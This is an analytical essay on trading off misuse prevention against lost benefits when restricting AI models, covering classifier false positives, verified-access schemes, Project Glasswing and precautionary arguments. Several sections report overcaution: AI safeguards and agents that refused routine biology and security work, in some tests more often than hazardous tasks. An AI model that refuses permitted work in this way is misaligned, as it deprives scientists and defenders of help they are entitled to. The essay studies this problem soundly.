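A safeguard in an AI model can block people who are developing medicines or repairing the software that criminals attack. This can do much more harm than a bank does when it holds a suspicious payment for a few hours, which only slightly inconveniences an honest customer.

Anderljung and Hazell include these losses in the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, along with effects on third parties. For example, if academics lose access to a model, the public loses their scrutiny of it. Preventing misuse can also benefit third parties. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in anti-spam technology. That much spam would make email far less useful to everyone.

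### Calculating the tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The product is the harm prevented for each dollar of benefit lost. Apart from running costs, a restriction is worthwhile if the product is above 1. (The paper's text at one point defines the Targetedness Ratio the other way up, but its formula and conclusions treat a high ratio as good.)

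Suppose, with invented numbers, that people send a model a million dual-use requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter stops 95 of the malicious requests but also blocks 1 percent of the other 999,900. That is 9,999 legitimate requests, or about 105 for each malicious one stopped. If each lost request was worth $2 to the user, the filter costs users about $20,000. Its benefits exceed that cost only if the malicious requests it stops would have caused more than about $210 of harm each, on average.

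Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

| Change to the example | Break-even harm per malicious request |
|---|---|
| None | $210 |
| The filter catches 99 malicious requests instead of 95 | $202 |
| The filter blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests instead of 1% | $21 |
| Only ten of the million requests are malicious | $2,105 |
| Half the blocked attackers succeed elsewhere | $421 |

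A tenfold cut in false positives makes the filter ten times easier to justify, while catching a few more attackers hardly helps. Legitimate users can also switch to another model. If half of them got an equally good answer elsewhere, as half the attackers did, the break-even point would return to $210.

The same filter could therefore be justified in biology but not in fraud. A one-in-a-million chance of contributing to $1 billion of damage is an expected harm of $1,000, well above every figure in the table except the one for very rare attackers. If a request for a scam email would do $5 of harm on average, that is below every figure in the table.

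### Toxins, images and phishing

Most of these numbers are unknown, so Anderljung and Hazell also judge a restriction on a capability by whether later measures are weak, the harm is large, or legitimate users would be little affected. They treat each of these conditions as strengthening the case for a restriction, though their abstract reads as if all three are required.

The harm from misuse can be large compared with the benefits or large in absolute terms. An application that undresses people in photographs does so little good that society loses almost nothing by banning it. Drug-discovery models may do much more good than harm, but a new chemical weapon would be so bad that it is worth putting a lot of resources into a precise restriction.

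Toxin prediction is Anderljung and Hazell's strongest case for restrictions, because defending the public against an unknown poison is very hard. A company could offer its drug-discovery model only through its own service, block designs above a certain toxicity, and log who requested what. Researchers working on antidotes could apply to see the blocked designs. A determined attacker might still train another model, since the researchers who generated 40,000 toxic molecules in 2021 built their model from public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions would still reduce the number of capable attackers, but that screening chemical orders is probably even more important.

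They are less keen on filters for image generators. A filter that blocks violent words may miss "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid", and one that blocks sexual words may stop a picture of someone swimming breaststroke. They expect such filters to block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. An invisible mark in every picture has almost no effect on legitimate users, and it helps social media platforms find and label fakes.

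It is hard to stop a model from writing phishing emails because they look so much like marketing, and detecting AI-written text doesn't solve this. An early OpenAI detector caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 emails were AI-written. The detector would correctly flag 26 and wrongly flag 81, and many of the 26 would be harmless. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that AI companies investigate users who repeatedly produce suspicious messages, but they think better email filters may be more effective.

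### What companies have measured

AI companies often use safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested one such system on 5,000 real conversations with Claude. The system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that a newer version flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic.

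These rates look small because they are shares of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. If one request in 200 concerned biology or chemistry (another invented figure) and all the flagged requests were among them, an overall rate of 0.05 percent would mean blocking a tenth of them. Scientists could find the model very frustrating even if the average user noticed nothing.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company expected many false positives but feared that misuse could be catastrophic. Blocked requests go to a weaker Claude model, so users lose some quality rather than the whole answer. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that this happened in under 5 percent of sessions across all restricted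 subjects.

How much benefit was lost to the broad filter depends on what Anthropic would have done without it. Biologists lost a lot compared with an unrestricted release. But Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months until it had better safeguards. Compared with a delay, biologists lost little and everyone else got the model sooner.

By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. The change mostly helps people asking everyday medical or educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic accepts that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

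Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in the company's coding tool than with Fable 5. Part of this fall came from a policy change, because Anthropic now lets ordinary users look for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) in software. A company can reduce false positives by permitting more as well as by making fewer mistakes, so falling rates don't necessarily show that classifiers are getting more accurate.

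### Blocked scientists and security researchers

Refusal rates are much higher in tests aimed at professional biology. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, gave AI agents 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biological hazard. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that the 16 agent setups refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine tasks, and between 1 and 62 percent of the dangerous ones. Nearly all refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the dangerous ones, so their Targetedness Ratio on this test was below 1, the ratio for a filter that blocks requests at random.

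The test was deliberately designed to be hard for the filters. The hazardous tasks avoided obvious warning words, while many routine ones contained terms such as "pathogen". Careless attackers would presumably trigger the filters more often. The results still reflect poorly on the safeguards, because the attackers who matter most in biology are likely to be careful.

LatchBio suggests that models would do better if they could reason about a request before a filter blocks it, but the evidence is weak so far. When LatchBio asked models to judge tasks instead of performing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok refused between 14.5 and 19.6 percent of the dangerous ones, up from 13 percent. But in one of the judging setups, GPT-5.5 itself also refused 20 percent of routine tasks, up from 4 percent when it had to do the work.

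In May 2026, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, which helped build the test, wrote of using leading models for bioengineering that "my daily experience is one of frustration". OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some beneficial research.

Security researchers had similar complaints in April 2026, when Claude began blocking work that it had done days earlier. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that one researcher, Tim Becker, tried to resume several sessions of exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw) and got the same error each time. Once the system had flagged something in a conversation, it could reject even a simple follow-up, and researchers had to start again. A professional can therefore lose hours of work to a false positive, so the $2 in the invented example is far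 too low for such users. These complaints don't show how many people had the problem.

### Access for verified users

A company can let known professionals do work that it blocks for others. Guru and colleagues describe how Anthropic separates the two kinds of request in cybersecurity. It blocks plainly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware, for everyone, but allows higher-risk dual-use work through a verification scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers by December 2026:

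| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

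Exempting verified users could greatly improve the tradeoff. Suppose they had sent 8,000 of the 9,999 legitimate requests that the hypothetical filter blocked. With the exemption, and if no attacker gets verified, the filter still stops 95 malicious requests but blocks only 1,999 legitimate ones, so the break-even harm falls from $210 to $42. If five of those 95 malicious requests got through on stolen verified accounts, the break-even harm would be $44.

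That calculation treats all attackers as equally harmful, which is probably too optimistic. Anyone who goes to the trouble of stealing a verified account is likely to be more dangerous than the average attacker, and the account gives them a less restricted model. Anthropic therefore requires stronger login security at the higher tiers and normally keeps users' data so that it can look for misuse. But these conditions also add to the burden on legitimate users.

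Experiences of the scheme differ. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the scheme to the checks banks run on customers, and wonders whether Anthropic wants to prevent harm or to avoid liability for it. Anthropic's motive doesn't affect the calculation, but a company worried mainly about liability would have little reason to care how much legitimate work it blocked.

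OpenAI has similar schemes. AppSec Santa reports that the company restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders in April 2026, and its life-science programme offers selected institutions a less restricted service. Anthropic has enrolled the first participants in a programme for biologists that it developed with the US government.

### What defenders did with the access

The largest trial of restricted access began in April 2026. Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to selected organisations under the name Project Glasswing so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after about a month, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high-severity or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of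 its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 sets of tests, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The review could not establish how much better the model was at finding flaws. Partners found far more flaws than before, but they were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free use from Anthropic, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

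A test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports this doubt. Its maintainers had already checked the code with other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more vulnerability, of low severity. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in this work may be that it raises fewer false alarms, partly because it can prove a flaw is real by writing an exploit for it.

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. By late May, maintainers of open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers, had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Some asked the company to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight. The number patched may be higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

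Outsiders have also questioned the figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that one of Anthropic's public records listed 202 fixed flaws while another listed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5 percent serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Garrity works for a company that sells help with prioritising vulnerabilities, but anyone can check these numbers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

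Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 disclosures of serious vulnerabilities from notable organisations in June, over 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The increase can't all be attributed to Glasswing, because OpenAI was running a similar effort called Daybreak.

This suggests that defenders without Mythos Preview lost less than the figure of 10,000 flaws would suggest. Generally available models could already find many flaws, and customers used one of them, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 in three weeks. These customers were faster than the open-source volunteers largely because they were repairing their own code. The restriction mainly withheld skill at writing exploits, which helps defenders confirm a flaw but is also what an attacker needs. That makes the restriction fairly well targeted,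 at least while no rival sells a model with the same skill to everyone.

### Who gets access?

Restricted access favours organisations that can prove who they are, which tend to be large and established. The think tank IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, says Glasswing was limited at launch to a few major technology companies. Forrester argues that approval requirements and high prices widened the gap between haves and have-nots in cybersecurity.

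Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic's June expansion brought the number of organisations with access to about 200, with new members in 15 countries and in industries such as power and healthcare. Smaller users also benefit indirectly, because everyone who updates Firefox gets Mozilla's fixes.

Verification rules still put small organisations at a disadvantage. Individuals can apply only for Anthropic's lowest tier. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential must have been in business for at least a year and employ two testers with professional certificates to get Red Team Access. Two skilled testers who started a firm six months ago would have to wait, while an established competitor could already offer clients faster tests. Biologists applying to OpenAI for access need an institution that has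 a service agreement with the company.

Access can also depend on an organisation's nationality and customers. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers whether someone could compel an organisation to share its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. According to DIGIT, US export controls, since lifted, had earlier forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from foreign users.

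Much of this discrimination is hard to avoid, because a new firm or an unknown researcher abroad is harder to check. But it disadvantages defenders who may need the most help. A small hospital can search its own source code for flaws with an ordinary model. To prove that an attacker could use one of those flaws to reach patients' records, it may have to pay a firm that has already passed the checks.

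## Should mitigation aim to reduce harms or to maximise benefits?

People with a harm-first view think mitigation should mainly reduce harms, while people with a benefit-first view think it should mainly preserve and increase benefits. Suppose access to the best hacking model is restricted to keep it from criminals, and a small hospital therefore has to pay an outside firm to test its systems. People with a harm-first view would often accept that cost, while those with a benefit-first view would want good evidence that the restriction prevents something worse. Hardly anyone holds either view without exceptions, since that would mean banning AI to avoid its harms or ignoring fraud because only benefits count.

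### Why harms might come first

Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy person to save five patients who need organs. A common explanation is that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. On this view, a company does something worse by releasing a model that helps someone make a poison than by withholding a model that would have helped find a medicine.

This argument supports restrictions less clearly than it seems to. The company that sells the model may have been reckless, but it doesn't poison anyone. A government that forbids a model stops someone else from helping patients, which is closer to blocking the road to a pharmacy than to declining to pay for the medicine. If that comparison is right, duties not to harm count both for and against restrictions.

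Harm-first advocates also argue that some harms are permanent, whereas society can usually recover a delayed benefit. If a company holds back a model for six months, the world gets it six months late, but nobody can undo a pandemic. However, people may die during the delay, and their deaths are just as permanent. In the invented example about DNA screening, a six-month delay prevented about 5,000 expected deaths. If the same delay also held up a medicine that saves 10,000 lives a year, about 5,000 people would die for lack of it. Irreversibility therefore matters most for disasters from which society might never recover, and much less for fraud, where a bank can refund the victim.

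Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a more practical argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he explains why the company talks more about risks than benefits. He argues that powerful market forces drive the development of AI and many of its benefits, but "the risks are not predetermined", so deliberate effort can change them more. For example, an AI company can charge for helping to discover a drug, but it doesn't usually compensate the victims when a fraudster uses its model.

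This argument is about where extra effort does the most good, so someone who thinks a dollar of harm and a dollar of lost benefit matter equally can accept it. It supports research on better safeguards more strongly than it supports restrictions, because restrictions remove some of the benefits the market would have delivered.

Amodei says market forces drive "many (not all)" of AI's benefits. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, suggest some important exceptions, arguing that neither companies nor universities have enough reason to develop AI that helps groups cooperate, combats climate change or improves moral reasoning. Markets also reward some safety work, since businesses will pay for a model that resists prompt injection. But by January 2026 Amodei was arguing that competition made it ever harder for companies to focus on the risk of AI systems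 acting on their own, and that legislation was the only solution. Lockwood, who quotes the passage, adds that a few careful companies are not enough if the others don't take safety seriously.

### The precautionary principle

Harm-first advocates often appeal to the precautionary principle. Under its best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. During the climate negotiations of 1991, when the science was less settled, Vanuatu's ambassador argued that small island states could not wait for proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

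Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the principle applies to AI, and that together with the human right to life it obliges states to regulate. They are mainly concerned with AI systems that escape human control and cause human extinction, but their reasoning would also cover an engineered pandemic. They discuss versions of the principle that differ greatly in strength:

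| Version | What it means for a new AI model |
|---|---|
| Permission to act | A government may restrict the model before anyone has proved it dangerous |
| Duty to act | A government must respond to credible warnings about the model |
| Reversed burden of proof | The developer may not release the model until it has shown that the model is safe |

Druzin and colleagues favour reversing the burden of proof for AI because developers hold most of the information about their models. They accept that this reversal doesn't yet have enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach does not automatically reverse the burden of proof.

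A strict reversed burden of proof would amount to a ban on general-purpose models, because nobody can prove that such a model will never help a criminal. A rule that only permits governments to act demands too little, because it doesn't tell them when to act. A duty to respond to credible warnings is more useful, though governments would still have to decide which warnings are credible and how much benefit to give up.

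Critics say that precaution leaves out the burdens that restrictions impose. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio wording already requires measures to be cost-effective, which means choosing the least burdensome way to reach a given level of safety. If two filters stop the same attackers, for example, a government should prefer the one with fewer false positives. But this doesn't establish whether stopping those attackers justifies even that filter's false positives. Druzin and colleagues also point out that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom critics of precaution often cite, accepts a large margin of safety against potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That is a good reply for engineered pandemics, but not for ordinary scams, because banks can measure what those cost.

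The principle can also lead to opposite decisions depending on whether people apply it to each AI system or to all of them together. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that each new system may add very little risk and a lot of value, so precaution gives no reason to stop it, yet all the systems together may add enough risk to call for caution. In the earlier example of ten models that each add a small risk, someone who applied the principle to each release would approve all ten, while someone who applied it to the whole series might stop the series. The principle doesn't specify whether to assess releases separately or together. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will consider the combined risk, given their short-term thinking about climate change.

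Precaution has also restricted technologies with large potential benefits. In *Risky Business*, Read and Burnham describe how the Philippine Supreme Court relied on the precautionary principle to act against genetically modified crops. Scientists in the Philippines and America called the ruling anti-science, though others strongly defended it.

### Why benefits might come first

Advocates of maximising benefits argue that missing out on a cure is a loss like any other, and one that officials tend to overlook. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay from the newsletter Out of Control, makes this case against a proposal that the US government approve AI models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines.

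*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, one of the heart drugs called beta blockers. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and by the essay's account took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted in an article from the think tank AEI, explains why a regulator might let this happen. Newspapers write about the victims when the FDA approves a bad drug, but the people who die because it delayed a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard", since nobody can identify them.

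Thalidomide caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers had taken it. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who argue that the American drug law passed in response would have done little to prevent that disaster. They also argue that, by keeping useful medicines off the market, the law has caused more deaths than it has prevented.

Restrictions also fall most heavily on people who obey them, because criminals can lie about who they are or switch to another model. The essay adds that large companies can afford legal fees and delays that would ruin a start-up or a university laboratory. It does support some mitigation, such as voluntary testing, common standards and early access for people who defend computer systems.

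Brian Williamson, a policy consultant, argues in an article on the EU AI Act for the think tank CEPA that rules based on feared risks can increase risk. If a government puts extra duties on AI and none on people doing the same job, organisations may keep using people even where AI is safer. In another article, Williamson cites a study in which an eight-week delay to breast cancer surgery raised the risk of death by 17 percent. If AI could shorten the wait, a rule that slowed its adoption would lead to more deaths.

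This argument fits accidents better than misuse, because a fraudster's use of a chatbot isn't a safer replacement for anything. The nearest equivalent in misuse is software repair. If a safeguard stops a defender from finding a flaw, and an attacker later finds it by other means, the safeguard has contributed to the attack.

AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) therefore recommends rules for specific applications instead of general rules for AI models. That could work well for a medical tool with a known purpose and a responsible owner. But fraud is already illegal, and fraudsters don't register their applications, so specific rules against misuse have to bind someone other than the fraudster, as the British refund rule binds banks.

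### How far does the comparison with drugs go?

The history of drug approval also supports the other side. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes a medicine that killed children in the 1930s, when no law required safety tests. Basic testing would have shown that the medicine was toxic. A year later, Congress passed the law that created much of the modern system. The people the FDA has saved from bad drugs are as hard to identify as those who died waiting for good ones, so a fair count has to estimate both.

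Approval also gave companies a reason to find out whether their drugs worked. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that little was known about whether drugs worked until an agency required such research before they could be sold. A similar requirement could give AI companies a reason to measure whether their safeguards reduce actual harm, which few have done.

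But drugs differ from AI models in who bears the risk. When AIDS patients protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988 for access to experimental treatments, they were asking to take a risk with their own lives. The victims of a cyberattack never agreed to any risk, so the case for letting people choose is weaker with AI models.

The harm from delay also differs between drugs and AI models. A patient with no other treatment may lose the whole benefit of a drug that comes late, whereas most people can keep using last year's AI model and lose only the improvement the new one would bring. That loss could still be large, because one model may improve work in medicine, software and many other fields at once.

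The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model stays current. This comparison exaggerates the burden of approval, since the drug figure includes the time spent discovering and studying the drug. Even so, a review of several months would use up much of a model's useful life. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA for many years, also warns in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a simple copy of drug approval would be poorly suited to the risks of the most advanced AI.

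### Counting what is left after the harm

Brian Jackson of the research organisation RAND considers harms and benefits together by asking how much benefit remains after subtracting the harm. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries competing over AI focus too much on who builds the most advanced system first. The winner gets many years of benefits, but also many years of harms from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that starts later but handles the harms better could end up ahead.

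Jackson describes four possible futures, in which AI brings a large net benefit, a small net benefit, a small net cost or a large net cost. The benefits are large in all four, and only the costs vary. In an illustration of the two middle cases, the runner-up's costs are 5 percent lower than the winner's, and the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner in both cases.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year once it has the technology, and the runner-up gets it five years late:

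| Winner's yearly cost | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | When the runner-up catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 905 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 16 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Already ahead when it starts |

If the harm from misuse and accidents is small compared with the benefits, speed matters far more than safety, but if the harm is nearly as large as the benefits, a small improvement in safety is worth years of delay. Jackson assumes the size of the harm and does not estimate it, so the argument doesn't show that countries should slow down.

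Harm can also reduce benefits indirectly. The think tank IFP warns that a political backlash against disruption from AI could produce badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Someone who cared only about benefits would still have reason to prevent scandals that might lead to such bans.

### When the two aims coincide

If people count every gain and loss on one scale and give them equal weight, reducing harm and maximising benefit become the same aim. Suppose that policy A brings benefits of 100 and harm of 30, while policy B, which restricts AI more, brings benefits of 60 and harm of 5. (These numbers are invented, as are all the others for A and B.)

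An adviser who aims to maximise benefits subtracts harm from benefit and gets 70 for policy A and 55 for policy B. An adviser who aims to reduce harms, but counts a forgone benefit as a loss, adds up the losses under each policy. These are 30 under A and 45 under B, where people suffer 5 in harm and miss out on 40 in extra benefit they would have had under A. Both advisers prefer A by 15.

This works for any set of policies. If M is the largest benefit that any of them offers, the total loss from a policy is:

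Total loss = harm + (M − benefit) = M − (benefit − harm)

Since M is the same for every policy, whichever has the smallest total loss also has the largest net benefit.

The advisers can disagree once one of them gives harm extra weight. If each unit of harm counts w times as much as a unit of benefit, A scores 100 − 30w and B scores 60 − 5w. The scores are equal when w is 1.6:

| Weight on harm | Score for A | Score for B | Better policy |
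|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 55 | A |
| 1.6 | 52 | 52 | Neither |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | B |
| 3 | 10 | 45 | B |

A complete ban, with no benefit and no harm, would score 0. It would beat policy B only if harm counted more than 12 times as much as benefit. Someone can therefore give harm much more weight than benefit and still oppose a ban.

People with the same values may also disagree about A and B because they estimate the harms differently. If A's harm is 50 instead of 30, its net benefit is 50, and B is better even when harms and benefits are weighted equally. Someone who expects little misuse will therefore see someone who expects a lot as putting harm reduction first, even if both give harms and benefits equal weight.

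Some measures avoid the conflict between reducing harms and maximising benefits. *AI Could Break Things*, an essay on AI policy, recommends making it harder to fake a caller's phone number, and cleaning the air in public buildings to slow the spread of viruses. Both measures build resilience without restricting AI models, and they would be useful even without AI. People on both sides can support them, though they still need funding.

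### Extreme losses

Policy A's score is the same whether it causes a certain harm of 30 or carries a 1 percent chance of a harm of 3,000, because the expected harm is 30 either way. Many people would consider the 1 percent chance worse. Homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, because they could not easily recover from losing a house. Likewise, someone who gives ordinary harm no extra weight might still choose B if A carried a small chance of ruin.

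This goes beyond the rule that the philosopher Huw Price recommends in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). Under that rule, the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Ranking risks by expected harm already follows this rule, so benefit-first advocates can accept it without giving extreme losses extra weight.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom shows where a calculation without that additional weight can lead. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and such an AI might prevent most of those deaths. In Bostrom's simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, they live another 1,400 years, but with probability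 p it kills everyone at once. Building it increases average life expectancy if:

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below about 97 percent. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be about 33 percent.

When Bostrom's model allows for waiting while safety research lowers the danger, it often favours a delay of up to several years, so Bostrom isn't recommending a 97 percent risk. But the model counts only people alive today. Bostrom notes that an earlier paper, which included future generations, found that even very long delays could be right if they reduced the risk of extinction. In a post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also says that deciding on the best timeline overall would require considering other factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, still calls the case for acceleration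 "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

The kind of benefit also matters. Bostrom describes a 2024 study in which the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might cause extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops improving people's lives. If AI also reduces deaths from other causes, the society can reasonably accept much more risk. People who already live comfortably may therefore have good reason to accept a risk for a cancer cure that they should refuse for cheaper consumer goods.

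### Who gains, who suffers and who decides?

Jackson acknowledges not considering whether the benefits go to one part of a population and the harm to another. Suppose policy A benefits only people who use AI at work, and harms pensioners who lose their savings to scammers using cloned voices. The net benefit is still 70, but the pensioners have no reason to welcome the policy.

The workers could in principle repay the pensioners in full and still be 70 better off. If a government made sure this happened, A would be hard to object to, at least for losses that money can repair. People may put extra weight on harm partly because they expect that nobody will repay the victims.

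Whittlestone and Clarke think that such disagreements will persist, because people who care most about total wellbeing will choose differently from people who care most about equality. They also expect marginalised groups to suffer more from misinformation and manipulative advertising, and to be less able to afford benefits such as personalised healthcare.

People who put reducing harm first disagree about which harms come first. One could want to spend money on preventing present-day fraud, and another on preventing a possible pandemic. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 research papers from two fields. Papers on AI ethics have mostly dealt with injustice and harms that people already suffer, while papers on AI safety have mostly tried to anticipate dangers from more capable systems. About 95 percent of the papers did not engage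 with the tensions between the two fields.

The two sides may also distrust different institutions. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects that companies racing to release products also judge whether those products are safe. Tabarrok's argument about the FDA gives a reason to distrust regulators, who take the blame for visible harm but seldom for delay. Both criticisms can be right, because a company is likely to put too little weight on harm to outsiders, and a regulator too little on benefits that never appear.

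Whittlestone and Clarke suggest that people who can't agree on the right outcome may still agree on a fair procedure, open to public scrutiny, revision and appeal. In 2022 they judged that no such procedure existed for AI. The think tank Chatham House proposes one for AI projects that governments run or fund. Before development, an assessor, perhaps an independent body, would weigh a project's expected benefits against its risks and ask whether something other than AI could do the job more safely. The proposal wouldn't cover a private company's decision to release a model.

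### Where governments stood in 2026

Official strategies differ in emphasis. According to Jackson, the US AI Action Plan of 2025 presents developing and deploying AI quickly as the way to gain national advantage. China's latest five-year plan and its "AI+" policy aim to spread AI through the economy, but call for risk monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. The European Commission's approach, based on the EU AI Act, gives safety and risk management a larger role. Jackson recommends treating good risk management as a way to get ahead of other countries, but none of the three takes this as its main approach.

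In 2026 the US government became more cautious about AI in practice than in its strategy. In December 2025 the White House issued an order to combat state laws on AI. But in May 2026, after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering a process in which future models would be "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) reports that the government's AI testing centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

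The White House soon retreated from the comparison. Tech Policy Press' *Trump abandons FDA for AI proposal* reports that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, played down Hassett's remarks. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, argued that Chinese and other models would soon have advanced hacking abilities anyway, so the government should strengthen American computer systems rather than constrain American companies. This argument from substitution is reasonable if those models were only months away, but weaker if defenders could have used those months to repair their software.

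Lawfare describes a proposed order under which companies could voluntarily give the government 90 days to examine a model before release. A company that took part would release its model later than a competitor that didn't, which would give companies a reason to stay out. It was also unclear whether the testing centre had the staff to examine every model in time.

By July, the government was influencing releases anyway. The Cato Institute (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had returned to the market with tighter limits after a government department approved it, and that OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, complains mainly that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. That should also worry people who put reducing harm first, because without a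 published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the government gave too much weight to harm or too little.

A government also can't find the right weight by asking voters whether they are worried about AI. A very worried voter can still prefer policy A to policy B, and a fairly relaxed one can prefer B because A's benefits seem trivial. A more useful poll would describe the benefits and harms of both policies, ask people to choose, and then change the numbers until they switched.

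## What evidence would decide between the two aims?

Research can settle what a restriction on an AI model would do, but not how much more a unit of harm should count than a unit of benefit, which depends on people's values. Khlaaf and West (2025) point out in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that governments have not agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable, and argue that the decision needs democratic deliberation.

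Six questions of fact matter most:

| Question | Answer that favours restriction | Answer that favours access |
|---|---|---|
| How much uplift does the model give? | Far more than other tools | Little more than a search engine |
| What do blocked attackers do? | Most give up | Most switch to another model |
| What do safeguards achieve? | Victims lose less | Only the number of refusals changes |
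| What benefits do people lose? | Legitimate users barely notice | Patients or defenders lose help they can't replace |
| How likely is extreme harm? | Likely enough to justify the cost | Far too unlikely |
| How fast can society adapt? | Defences need a few more months | Defences are already in place |

### What would have to be true?

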